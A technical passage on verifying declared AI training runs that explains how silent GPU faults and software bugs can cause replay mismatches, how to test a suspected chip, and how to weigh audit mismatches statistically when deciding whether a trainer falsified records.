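A hardware fault can also make an operation's inputs differ, so different inputs do not prove cheating. Lei and colleagues traced one incident at ByteDance to a GPU's memory. The GPU stored a correct intermediate value while computing the loss, but when it read the value back to compute the gradients, one bit had changed. The memory's error correction did not catch the change. In a Verde dispute, the input to the later operation would not match the output of the earlier one, just as if the trainer had swapped in other data.

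An undeclared operation is harder to blame on hardware, because a chip that miscalculates a sum does not usually replace one part of the program with another. It could still be an honest mistake, such as running an outdated version of the code. The referee establishes which result follows from the agreed procedure, but never why the other one is wrong.

### Software bugs that look like hardware faults

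Software bugs can also put a wrong result in an honest record. A bug that always gives the same wrong result causes no mismatch, so only bugs that change the result occasionally cause trouble.

One of these was the bug mentioned earlier that looked like a hardware fault in Aegis, ByteDance's monitoring system. The training software had read invalid input data, which caused a kernel to write outside its area of memory.

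Zhou and colleagues describe a bug that was even easier to mistake for a bad chip. It was a race condition, where the result depends on which of several simultaneous tasks finishes first. It corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and only when the data contained certain rare patterns. The error first appeared at step 3,081 in one run and at around step 1,535 in a later one. Engineers spent five days repeating experiments without finding the cause, then found it in about 15 minutes with OpGuard. The faulty code had been in PyTorch, the most widely used training software, for seven years.

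Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern, but a hardware fault caused it. They started ten runs from one checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. They took this randomness as a sign of a hardware fault, reasoning that a software error would typically occur at the same point each time, and they did find a defective GPU. But the PyTorch bug also occurred at different points, so a verifier cannot infer a hardware fault from randomness alone.

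Hardware faults can resemble software bugs just as closely. In another of Zhou and colleagues' cases, a one-bit hardware error sent a token to the wrong part of a model. About 30 operations later, the program stopped because two arrays had different shapes, which normally means a programmer made a mistake. The search for the cause took engineers 14 days by hand and about half an hour with OpGuard.

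It is hard to tell from the symptoms how common each cause is. Wan and colleagues list a month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. They attributed 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses to the users' code and 21 to the infrastructure, a category that includes hardware. They attributed one of the four NaN values to the code and three to the infrastructure.

A better test is to repeat the disputed operation on several healthy chips. Unlike a defect in one chip, a race condition can occur on any of them, so if the operation sometimes gives different results on chips with no known faults, the software is the likely cause. Once the operation has been located, repeating it many times takes little compute. If a bug changes the result once in ten attempts, three replays of the interval would all agree 73% of the time. Repeating only the disputed operation 100 times would almost certainly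 expose the bug, provided it occurs as often in isolation.

A software bug may not reappear when the verifier repeats an operation in isolation. Zhou and colleagues found that smaller replays change memory use and task timing. When they forced the GPUs to wait for one another during monitoring, four of the 20 bugs stopped appearing. A hundred identical results from an isolated operation are therefore evidence against a software bug, but they do not rule one out. The verifier should also repeat the full step, with the original number of GPUs if possible.

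## Comparing the error with what real faults produce

Once the search has ended at a single operation, the verifier can take the difference between the recorded output and the output that healthy chips give, and compare it with the errors of chips known to be faulty.

A few teams have studied such errors by running faulty machines beside healthy ones. Their data come from real defects, but from only a few dozen chips. Other teams have simulated thousands of faults, which gives better statistics, but the simulated faults may differ from real ones.

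### Errors on 15 faulty machines

Ma and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. Each of their 15 faulty machines trained a model in parallel with a healthy machine, using the same data and settings. In the first experiment, they compared the output of every attention block and every feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each word separately). After each comparison, they overwrote the faulty machine's output with the healthy one, so the next block started from correct numbers and any new difference must have arisen there.

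In a second experiment, they overwrote only the weights at the end of each step, to measure the gradient error of a single step. In a third, they let both machines train undisturbed.

The first experiment revealed errors on 12 of the 15 machines, and the machines differed enormously. These are the results for four of them in the attention blocks, while the machines were computing the loss:

| Machine | Share of values that were wrong | Average error of the wrong values at the worst moment |
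|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 times the correct value |
| 1 | 16 in a million | 99 times |
| 8 | 3 in a billion | 13.5 times |
| 14 | 6 in 100 billion | 1.1 times |

Machine 15 made even fewer errors. About 7 values in a quadrillion were wrong, all in the feed-forward part of the gradient calculation, and they were off by less than 2%.

The errors often came in bursts. Machine 7 computed correctly most of the time, with occasional spikes in errors. On machines 10 and 11, the errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a training run puts a heavy load on the system.

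Over the whole run, six machines made errors in the attention blocks of all 16 layers, and no layer stood out. A defective chip works on many parts of the network in turn and can corrupt any of them, so a verifier should not expect a hardware fault to affect only one part of the model.

The comparison seems to have prevented some errors. Machine 14 made very few in the first experiment, but in the second its gradients were wrong at every step. Ma and colleagues suspect that the constant interruptions in the first experiment reduced the load on the chips. The second experiment also used a larger model, which may explain part of the difference. In normal training, the shares of wrong values are probably higher than those in the table.

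### Errors on individual GPUs

Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance examined 23 defective GPUs and recorded the kernel in which each first went wrong. Four failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for models that send each word to a few specialised sub-networks, and three in attention. The other 12 failed in six other kinds of kernel, two in each, including kernels that rescale values or compute averages.

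The four GPUs that failed in matrix multiplication did so only in certain number formats. One gave wrong results only in 32-bit arithmetic and another only in 64-bit. The other two gave wrong results in both, as well as in 8-bit integers and TF32, a lower-precision version of the 32-bit format. All four computed correctly in the two 16-bit formats common in training. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and more complex.

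The size of the inputs also mattered on one of the three defective GPUs that the researchers used to multiply 32-bit matrices. That GPU failed only for inputs within certain ranges, while the other two gave errors for inputs of any size. The errors were smaller than 0.001 on one GPU and reached around 10,000 on another.

Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single execution unit in a GPU. The GPU had multiplied two matrices to produce a 768 by 2,048 matrix, and the wrong entries appeared at regular intervals along both the rows and the columns, mostly in groups of four neighbours. A GPU divides such a multiplication among many execution units, so the regular pattern suggested that one unit was at fault. The researchers had the program report which unit computed each wrong entry, and it was always unit 94. That unit failed only when it used its matrix circuits on bfloat16 numbers. Its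 other arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

That case shows that 16-bit matrix arithmetic can fail too, although it worked on the four GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested. By contrast, the memory fault that Lei and colleagues found flipped one bit in one stored number and showed no spatial pattern.

Lei and colleagues ran the same multiplication about 920,000 times on a third GPU, and its wrong answers varied. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. If a verifier repeats an operation on a suspect chip and gets a different wrong answer from the one in the record, the chip may still have caused the recorded error.

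### Simulated faults in the circuits of a GPU

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs down to its individual logic gates. In each simulation, they fixed one point in the circuits permanently at 0 or 1, which engineers call a stuck-at fault, and ran one of 63 small test programs. They reduced the GPU to two of its many processing units to limit the computation, which still took more than three million hours of simulator time. The simulations produced about 25,000 silent corruptions with 600 million wrong values:

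| Form of the wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

The large share of zeros matters because a zero can look like work the trainer skipped. In the simulations, zeros came mainly from faults in the control circuits, which distribute work within the GPU. Such a fault can stop a calculation from running.

Zeros may be less common in real training. The simulated programs started with their output memory set to zero, so a calculation that never ran left a zero behind. Training programs reuse memory, so the same fault could leave old data instead.

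Among the wrong values that were ordinary numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in only one bit. Tung and colleagues contrast this with the Alibaba study of CPUs, where 72% to 98% of errors were single-bit flips. A verifier who expects a hardware fault to flip exactly one bit would fail to recognize most of these simulated faults as hardware faults. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that holds its digits. Faults changed the exponent less often than the fraction, so most errors were moderate in size.

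A GPU processes data in groups of 32, and the errors often recurred every 16, 8, 4 or 2 positions, depending on which component was defective. Lei and colleagues saw similar regular spacing on a real GPU. Such spacing is evidence of a hardware fault, but its absence is only weak evidence against one, because a fault such as the flipped memory bit need not produce it.

The amount of corrupted output also depended on which component was defective. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing unit's output, while faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less.

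### How much faults harm the model

Experiments with planted faults give little reason to think a verifier can learn anything from the quality of the trained model, for instance by treating a sudden loss of performance as a sign of a hardware fault.

*LLM-PRISM* describes experiments of this kind by a team that shares members with Tung and colleagues' team. The researchers simulated faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and collected more than 6,000 error patterns. They then planted errors with these patterns in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models, with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 real H100s, one of which behaved as if it were defective. The errors occurred in anywhere from one in 1,000 training steps to every step.

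The researchers judged the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value, which is as close as repeated fault-free runs came to each other. Errors in up to 1% of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity, but damage appeared when errors affected 5% of steps or more.

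A chip that errs once a day would fall far below that level. If each step takes 20 seconds, the chip corrupts one of the day's 4,320 steps, or about 0.02%. Many faults that cause a mismatch will therefore not visibly harm the model.

In some of the remaining runs, the loss jumped and never recovered. In others, it settled at a worse level. Still others kept a normal loss while their weights drifted away from those of the fault-free run, and some of these models later did worse on reading tests. The number format also affected the outcome. With an 8-bit format, 41.9% of the smaller model's runs crashed and 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. With the 16-bit format FP16, 16.7% crashed and 11% finished with a changed perplexity.

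Altenbernd and Wiesner planted faults at a lower level, by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU. When they flipped bits in the fraction or the sign, the loss after 1,000 steps showed no measurable change. Only flips in the exponent mattered. They then used one of the harmful exponent bits to test how often a fault must occur to do damage:

| Share of steps with a planted fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
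|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

In longer runs, Altenbernd and Wiesner targeted the most damaging operations and planted a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the loss of a model with 60 million weights was 3.61 instead of 3.50. The faults had set the model back 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Altenbernd and Wiesner describe these experiments as stress tests with more faults than real training would have.

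The two studies disagree about which calculations are most vulnerable. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that faults did far more harm while the GPU was computing gradients than while it was computing the loss. In the *LLM-PRISM* runs, errors in the weight gradients did little harm, but errors in the layers' outputs did a lot. One reason may be that those runs averaged the gradients over 16 GPUs, which diluted the faulty GPU's errors in a way that isn't possible when training on a single GPU.

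When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on real faulty machines, the loss stayed almost the same as on healthy hardware, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on healthy hardware. Machine 13 computed correctly for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift about as fast as those on machines with far more errors. The researchers concluded that an error only starts the drift and that the training process then amplifies it.

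They also fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on six sets of questions. Machine 6 produced a model that got every answer wrong on two sets, where the model from healthy hardware scored 91% and 87%. In one case, the loss had jumped shortly before the end of training, which left no time to recover. The models from the other machines scored about as well as the healthy one. On five of the six sets, their answers differed from the healthy model's less often than did the answers of a model that saw the training data in a different order. On the sixth set, the answers of the models from six machines differed from the healthy model's more often than the reordered model's did.

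A normal model is therefore no evidence that the chips worked correctly, and a damaged model is no evidence that the trainer was dishonest, so the verifier has to examine the error itself.

### Where simulations and real faults disagree

Many simulations focus on matrix multiplication. Altenbernd and Wiesner planted faults only there, because it takes up between 43% and 97% of the running time of language models. Real faults are more widely spread, as they were in the 23 GPUs at ByteDance. Ma and colleagues tried to detect errors with checksums on matrix multiplications, but the checks raised frequent alarms on only one faulty machine. Some errors may have been too small to detect, or running the checks may have changed the load on the chips, but the researchers also suspect that many errors arose in other operations. An error outside matrix multiplication is therefore no reason to doubt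 that a hardware fault caused it.

Faults also differ in how consistently they cause errors. A stuck-at fault gives the same wrong result each time the same data pass through the same circuit. The real GPU that gave three different wrong results usually gave the correct one. Some real defects make signals arrive slightly too late, and whether this causes an error can depend on voltage and temperature. Tung and colleagues did not simulate such delays. They argue that the resulting errors would spread through the same circuits and look similar. This is plausible for the positions and bits affected, but it does not help predict when an error will occur. *LLM-PRISM* models irregular faults by having each one occur at random with a set probability.

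It is also unclear how many bits a typical fault changes. Tung and colleagues found that single-bit flips were in the minority, yet the *LLM-PRISM* runs gave them more weight than errors in several bits. No study of real GPUs has published comparable shares, or the share of wrong values that are zero. Some faulty chips may return zeros. On machine 6, the average error was exactly as large as the correct value in three places, which would happen if the chip had returned either zero or double the correct value.

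These gaps make it risky to score an error by how closely it resembles simulated ones. The number of chips involved is a more robust criterion, because it does not depend on the exact form of the error.

### Testing whether one chip accounts for the mismatch

None of these studies proposes this kind of test for verifying training, and nobody appears to have tried one. The following is a suggestion based on their methods.

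Ma and colleagues replaced wrong outputs with correct ones to stop errors from spreading. A verifier can instead insert the recorded wrong output into a replay on healthy hardware and check whether the rest of the replay then matches the record.

In this example with four operations, a chip returned 10 when it should have doubled 7 to get 14:

| Operation | Record | Healthy replay | Replay with the recorded output inserted |
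|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Double the result | 10 | 14 | 10 (inserted) |
| Subtract 1 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Square the result | 81 | 169 | 81 |

The healthy replay differs from the record in three places, but after the insertion the replay matches everywhere, so the chip made only one error. If the record had ended in 100 instead of 81, the last operation would still differ, and the verifier would have to explain a second error.

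A chip with a persistent fault may make many errors in one interval, as the machines with errors in all 16 layers suggest. The verifier should therefore continue after the first insertion. At each new difference, it inserts the recorded output again and notes which chip produced it. The resulting list of chips can be read as follows:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One insertion makes everything match | A single error on one chip |
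| Several insertions, all for the same chip | Repeated errors on one chip |
| Insertions for several chips in one machine | A fault that affects the whole machine, or several related faults |
| Insertions for chips throughout the cluster | A difference in settings, data or software |

Two unrelated chips could go wrong in the same interval, but this should be rare. The 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs, with about eleven incidents, has about 3,900 intervals if a step takes 20 seconds and an interval has 100 steps. If incidents are independent, an interval that contains one has about a 0.3% chance of containing another.

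A changed learning rate, by contrast, would alter every weight update, so the first mismatches would appear at the end of the first step, on every chip that updates weights. Inserting one recorded update would correct only that part of the model. The verifier would need to insert every update at every step that used the wrong rate.

The size of the error would not reveal this difference. With the simple update formula, a learning rate that is 5% too low makes the total update 5% too small. The worst machine that Ma and colleagues tested had a gradient error of 5.1%, which is almost the same size. The two cases differ in how the error is distributed, as in this example with three weights:

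| Weight | Correct update | Learning rate 5% too low | One wrong gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0950 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | −0.0400 | −0.0380 | −0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.0200 | 0.0190 | 0.0255 |

Both wrong updates differ from the correct one by about 5% overall. The lower learning rate shrinks every value in the update by the same proportion, while the wrong gradient value changes only one.

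A real fault can also change every weight. Training software usually computes the overall size of the gradient and scales the whole gradient down if it is too large. If a chip gets this size wrong, all the updates may change by the same factor. The verifier should therefore count the operations that went wrong, not the values that changed. In this case, inserting the one wrong number into the replay makes all its updates match the trainer's.

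Changed training data would show up even earlier, because the inputs would differ before any chip had computed anything, and the batch hashes would not match the sealed record. If the trainer had replaced data throughout the batch, the differences would begin in every data-parallel group at once.

### What the trainer must have saved

The test needs the starting checkpoint, the data and the list of chips, as does any replay that is followed by an inquiry into faults. It also needs hashes of results within a step, and the wrong output itself.

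Saving every output is impractical. The larger model in the experiments by Ma and colleagues had 32 layers and processed 256 texts per step, each 4,096 tokens long. One layer's output for one text contains about 16.8 million numbers, or 34 megabytes in bfloat16. Saving only one output per layer for each text would take about 275 gigabytes per step and 27 terabytes for an interval of 100 steps.

A hash takes almost no space, but the verifier cannot recover the wrong numbers from it. The verifier could flip each bit of the correct output in turn until the hash matched, which would take up to about 270 million attempts for one such output. This would usually fail if real faults resemble those that Tung and colleagues simulated, because most of those errors change several bits or many values.

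The test is therefore most practical when monitoring software flagged a possible error as it happened. Aegis, for example, saves the affected row of a suspicious matrix multiplication. The verifier can insert the logged rows into the replay, but the replay will still differ from the record if the log is missing any of the wrong rows.

The trainer could also save the data that chips send each other at certain points, at least for a few steps. The verifier could then insert a whole block of results at one of these points. This would narrow the error down to the work one chip did between two transfers, but not to a single operation.

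Even without saved outputs, the verifier can compare weights if the record includes checkpoints from just before and just after the faulty step. If all the updates are off by the same factor, that would point to the learning rate or the scaling of the gradient. An error confined to one weight matrix would point to how that matrix's gradient was calculated. The method is much less useful if training continued for many steps before the next checkpoint, because by then even a single error has spread through the whole model.

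### Why a fault-like error does not prove a fault

Real faults vary so much that almost any wrong output resembles one of them. Known errors range in size from less than a thousandth of the correct value to trillions of times that value. They may affect a single bit or most of a processing unit's output, and they occur in many kinds of operation. That an error resembles known faults is therefore weak evidence that hardware caused it.

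The insertion test has the same limit. It shows how many operations went wrong and on which chips, but the replay would also match if a person had changed the recorded output. A software bug could pass the test too, since Aegis has already caught one that looked like a hardware fault.

The test is more informative when it fails. If healthy hardware matches the record only after the verifier inserts outputs for chips throughout the cluster, a single defective chip cannot explain the mismatch. Even then, the trainer may have made an honest mistake, such as using the wrong kernel version or entering a setting incorrectly.

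An unfamiliar error does not prove dishonesty either. Published studies describe only a few dozen faulty GPUs and machines in any detail, and a new defect may produce a pattern nobody has seen before.

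## Testing the suspected chip

The form of an error cannot establish whether a chip caused it, but the verifier may still be able to test the chip. If the chip produces the same wrong result while the verifier watches, the trainer's explanation has support beyond the training record. Many defective chips compute correctly most of the time, so the test has to be long enough, and similar enough to the original work, to catch an error.

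### How many trials it takes

Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had raised an alarm on each defective GPU. They call the share of replays with a wrong result the GPU's occurrence rate. Among ByteDance's defective GPUs, the rate ranged from 100% to 0.000001%, or one replay in a hundred million.

If a chip errs with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to fall to 5%:

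(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. How long the test takes then depends on the length of one trial:

| Occurrence rate | Trials for a 95% chance | Time with a one-millisecond kernel | Time with a ten-second training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 seconds | 3.5 days |
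| 0.0001% | 3 million | 50 minutes | 11 months |
| 0.000001% | 300 million | 3.5 days | 95 years |

Only the suspected chip has the defect, so it must run every trial itself. The verifier should therefore keep each trial short by locating the disputed operation before testing the chip. If the chip gets that operation wrong once in a hundred million times, replaying the whole training step instead of the operation alone makes each trial 10,000 times as long without making the error more likely, unless the rest of the step helps to trigger it.

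Zheng and colleagues don't say how long their replays were. If each replay were a ten-second step, a GPU with the lowest error rate would take about 32 years on average to produce one error, so the lowest rates probably refer to short operations.

Such low rates still matter in a long run. A GPU completes about 390,000 steps in 90 days if each step takes 20 seconds. If it runs 1,000 kernels per step, a defect that spoils one kernel run in a hundred million would cause about four errors. A verifier who has found one isolated mismatch therefore shouldn't expect the chip to fail within the first few hundred trials.

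Searching a whole cluster for such a chip takes far more computation than testing one suspect. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a GPU with a rate of 0.01% by replaying the job on groups of machines would take nearly three times as much computation as the entire training run.

### An error rate without a unit

The number of trials is only as good as the rate behind it, and one published rate is easy to misread. For the GPU that gave three different wrong results in about 920,000 repetitions of one matrix multiplication, Lei and colleagues put the error rate at 2 in a billion but give no unit. It can't be a rate per replay:

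920,000 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.002 expected errors

At least three errors occurred, or about one per 300,000 replays. The rate is higher if any of the wrong results occurred more than once. The published rate may count wrong numbers instead of wrong replays. If each product contained about 1,600 numbers, three wrong numbers would give a rate of about 2 in a billion. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the size of the matrices.

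A verifier who took the figure as an error rate per replay would plan 1.5 billion replays, which would take 17 days at a millisecond each. If the chip made one error per 300,000 replays, 15 minutes of testing would be enough.

A short test would probably miss the fault in the same GPU. One in 50 of its training runs diverged. If the true rate for that task is 2%, ten runs would have an 18% chance of exposing the fault, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 150 runs.

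### How standard diagnostics perform

Chip makers supply their own test programs, and either side in a dispute might want to rely on them. Three ByteDance papers report how many known bad GPUs or machines such programs found:

| Source | Test | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Nvidia's extended diagnostics | 70% |
| Lei and colleagues | The vendor's diagnostics | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nvidia's extended diagnostics | 30% |
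| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 70% and 2 of 8, because a test that catches 70% of bad machines would catch two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to ByteDance's screening before training. Suppose a cluster has 100 bad GPUs and a test catches 70 of them before training starts. If engineers rerun the test on the remaining 30, it will catch only those that it missed by chance the first time or that have deteriorated since.

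Screening may also explain the 30% that Zheng and colleagues found, since their GPUs came from the same company's clusters. Wan and colleagues don't describe how they arrived at 70%. A suspected chip in a large training run has usually passed some screening already, so the lower figures are the better guide.

Chips have also passed the manufacturer's tests before they reach a data centre. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that for every type of computing chip in data centres, at least ten times as many defective chips pass those tests as industry targets allow.

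Failing a diagnostic does not prove that a chip is faulty either. Wan and colleagues report that imperfect tools sometimes flagged healthy machines. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, Nvidia's diagnostics identified the right GPU in only 60% of cases, while GPU-Burn found fewer faults but always identified the right GPU.

Real training workloads make a better test. Offline stress tests that used production workloads found 10 of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that trains a model deterministically on a single server and compares the checkpoints across runs to find servers that occasionally go wrong. Even so, tracing 37 interruptions to seven servers took between several hours and several days per investigation.

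One of those investigations began with 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held them, then used diagnostic tools to help confirm the fault. A verifier who has located a mismatch also knows where to look.

### Why a defective chip can pass a test

Many defects cause errors only for certain input values. When Lei and colleagues scaled the failing operation's two input matrices by different factors, the GPU made errors only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. They conclude that even a test modelled on the structure of the training job can miss a faulty GPU, because it cannot cover all the inputs that training produces.

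Two 32-bit numbers can form 2⁶⁴ pairs, so a circuit that performs a billion multiplications per second would need about 585 years to try every pair. A verifier that has located a mismatch can instead test the chip on the inputs that went with the wrong result.

Matching the inputs may not be enough to reproduce a fault. According to Meta, silent faults also depend on the chip's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age, so engineers cannot always reproduce them. Ma and colleagues say that the silent faults seen in large training runs usually come from latent defects, which appear only under certain conditions. A kernel running alone may leave the chip cooler than full training did, or put a different load on its power supply. Heavy monitoring can also hide the error, as it did on two of ByteDance's GPUs.

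A restart can hide a defect for weeks. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU in which a diagnostic tool had found a memory fault. Immediately after a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test, so anyone who tested it only then would have declared it healthy. A month later the silent corruption returned, Aegis detected it, and the diagnostic tool reported the same memory fault again.

### Carrying out the test

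ByteDance's routine is a useful starting point. After SDCHunter singles out a GPU, engineers first run the hardware diagnostics and send the GPU for repair if it fails. If it passes, they repeatedly rerun the work that raised the alarm and gradually narrow it down to a kernel that reproduces the error. Zheng and colleagues advise operators to keep the data needed for this replay, and warn against accepting a GPU just because it has passed a fixed-length stress test.

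That routine suits a company that wants to get its cluster running again. It needs some changes to settle a dispute between a trainer and a verifier, and no published procedure seems to cover such disputes. The following protocol is a suggestion based on the findings above.

The verifier or a neutral party should take custody of the chip as soon as the mismatch makes it suspect, and check its serial number against the sealed list of which chip did which work. Otherwise the trainer may routinely repair or discard the chip. A dishonest trainer could swap it for one that it knows to be bad, or tamper with its settings until it fails.

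Delay weakens the test even if everyone is honest. Defective GPUs tend to get worse with use, so a chip that spends another six months in service may fail the test even though it was healthy during the disputed run. If possible, the first trials should be run in the original machine without restarting it, since a restart can suppress the symptoms.

The chip should then repeat the disputed operation with the exact inputs, kernel and number format of the original run. Zheng and colleagues decided against testing with a smaller model because it would change the order of the kernels and the range of the values. The verifier can take the inputs from its replay on healthy hardware if the replay and the record still agreed at that point. It should first compare only the operation's final output with the correct one, and add closer monitoring only after an error appears.

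If the operation produces no error on its own, the verifier should next run it with the kernels that came before and after it, while the other chips in the machine are also running. This brings the temperature, timing and electrical load closer to those of training, but each trial takes longer, so the verifier can run fewer of them.

The clock settings, driver and firmware should also match those of the original run. The standard diagnostics should come after the replays, because they can alter the machine. In one case described by Wan and colleagues, Nvidia's diagnostics removed a lock that engineers had set on the clock frequency, and the GPUs then ran more slowly than intended.

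Several healthy chips of the same type should run the same operation the same number of times, in the same kind of machine. Errors on these control chips would point to a software bug, such as a race condition, or to a flaw in the chip's design. Whoever compares the outputs doesn't need to know which came from the suspected chip.

If the suspected chip fails its tests, the verifier can also move it to another machine. An error that moves with the chip suggests that the chip is faulty, while one that stays behind suggests a problem with the power supply or another part of the original machine. The verifier should move the chip only after the other tests, because moving it requires switching it off.

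Both sides should agree on the number of trials before the test starts. Otherwise, a trainer hoping for an error could keep asking for more time, and a verifier hoping for a clean result could stop early. Running 300 million trials of a one-millisecond kernel would take three and a half days and cover even the lowest occurrence rate at ByteDance. A week allows about 60,000 trials of a ten-second step, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an error only if the error rate is at least one in 20,000.

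### Interpreting the result

If the suspect chip reproduces the recorded error bit for bit while the control chips compute correctly, a hardware fault is by far the best explanation. A trainer who made up the wrong value would have had to choose exactly the one that this chip produces from these inputs. The match is more convincing if the error consists of many unusual numbers than if it is a single zero, which skipped work could also produce.

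If the suspected chip reruns the disputed operation and produces a wrong result different from the recorded one, that still supports the trainer's account, because a faulty chip's errors can vary. It shows that the chip can fail on this operation, but not that it produced the recorded value.

The support is weaker again if the chip handles the disputed operation correctly and fails only on other work. Even a proven defect may not have caused the mismatch. At ByteDance's rate of one bad GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours, the 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would include about eight bad ones. If a trainer falsified the work of a GPU picked at random, the chance of picking one of the eight would be less than one in a thousand. But a trainer who already knew of a bad GPU could place the false result there, and the diagnostics would appear to confirm its claim of a hardware fault.

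After n trials without an error, the verifier can be 95% confident that the occurrence rate under the test conditions is below about 3 ÷ n. For 300 million trials, that limit is one in a hundred million. A clean result doesn't refute the trainer's claim, because the chip may have been hotter during training or may have restarted since.

After a transient fault, even a perfect test finds nothing. How often an honest trainer would face this problem depends on how common transient faults are. Lei and colleagues reproduced every incident that Aegis detected, each on the GPU where it had occurred, and they conclude that persistent defects cause most silent faults in training.

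The sample is small, however. If each of the 13 GPUs is treated as an independent case, transient faults could still make up about a fifth of the total (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). ByteDance also had more time to catch errors than a short test allows. Some of its GPUs trained for days between errors, so a faulty chip could run for an hour without one.

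## Weighing the evidence when mismatches are found

If a suspected chip passes every test, the mismatch could still be due to either a transient fault or a false record. The verifier then has to judge from other evidence, starting with how many of the audited intervals failed.

At ByteDance's rate, the example run of 90 days on 10,000 GPUs would have 11 silent faults. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every 13 minutes, which divides the run into 10,000 intervals, and each fault falls in a different interval. The verifier replays 100 intervals chosen at random.

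### How many mismatches an honest trainer should expect

If the trainer is honest, the average number of mismatches in such an audit is

100 × 11 ÷ 10,000 = 0.11

A single audit finds a whole number of mismatches, usually zero. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number when events are rare and independent and only their average is known. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

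P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. For one mismatch this gives e^(−0.11) × 0.11, or about 9.9%. Adding up the cases, an honest trainer has a 10% chance of at least one mismatch, a 0.6% chance of two or more and a 0.02% chance of three or more.

A rule that rejects the trainer after any mismatch would therefore reject one honest trainer in ten. ReplayAudit uses this rule. Xia and colleagues report no false alarms in 15,000 simulated audits of clean runs, but their simulation contained no silent hardware faults, so it doesn't show how often the rule would reject honest trainers on ordinary hardware.

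### How far the count shifts the odds

If a trainer also misdeclared 300 other intervals, or 3% of the run, 311 intervals would fail a replay, including the 11 with faults. An audit of 100 intervals would then find 3.11 mismatches on average.

| Mismatches found | Chance if the trainer is honest | Chance with 300 false intervals | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 4.5% | 1 to 20 |
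| 1 | 9.9% | 13.9% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.54% | 21.6% | 40 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 22.4% | 1,100 to 1 |

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a finding if the trainer is dishonest, divided by its chance if the trainer is honest. One mismatch is almost worthless as evidence here, because a trainer with 300 false intervals would usually have more than one. The ratio for a single mismatch is highest for a trainer with about 90 false intervals, and even then it is only 3.7 to 1.

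To get from the ratio to a judgement, the verifier also needs prior odds, which express how likely dishonesty seemed before the audit:

odds after the audit = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If one trainer in a hundred cheats on this scale, one mismatch raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to 1.4%, two raise it to 29% and three to 92%. If one trainer in ten cheats, the probabilities after one, two and three mismatches are 14%, 82% and 99%.

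The verifier should finish all 100 replays, even after a mismatch, because the number of mismatches affects how strongly the result points to cheating. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a peer-to-peer network for running trained models, measures an audit method by its detection rate, the chance that it flags a cheat, and its false-flag rate, the chance that it flags honest work. For the whole audit in this example, these rates are 95.5% and 10.4%, a ratio of about 9 to 1. A verifier who knows only that the audit failed has to use that ratio, although the actual number of mismatches might justify 1.4 to 1 or 1,100 to 1. ReplayAudit stops at the first rejection, so it can't provide that number.

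### Why the selection must be random

The table assumes that every interval was equally likely to be picked. ReplayAudit instead takes 80% of its checks from the 15% of steps with the most unusual loss and update size. In real fine-tuning runs, Xia and colleagues found that this group contained 60% of the steps with a falsely raised learning rate. For skipped updates, the share was 20% in one run and zero in two others.

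Suppose the verifier picks its 100 intervals in this way, and all 11 faults disturbed the loss enough to put their intervals in the top group. The expected number of honest mismatches then rises from 0.11 to 0.61. If the trainer's 300 false intervals were skipped updates that all stayed out of the top group, they would add only 0.60 to the expected number of mismatches. Three mismatches would then favour dishonesty by about 4 to 1 instead of 1,100 to 1.

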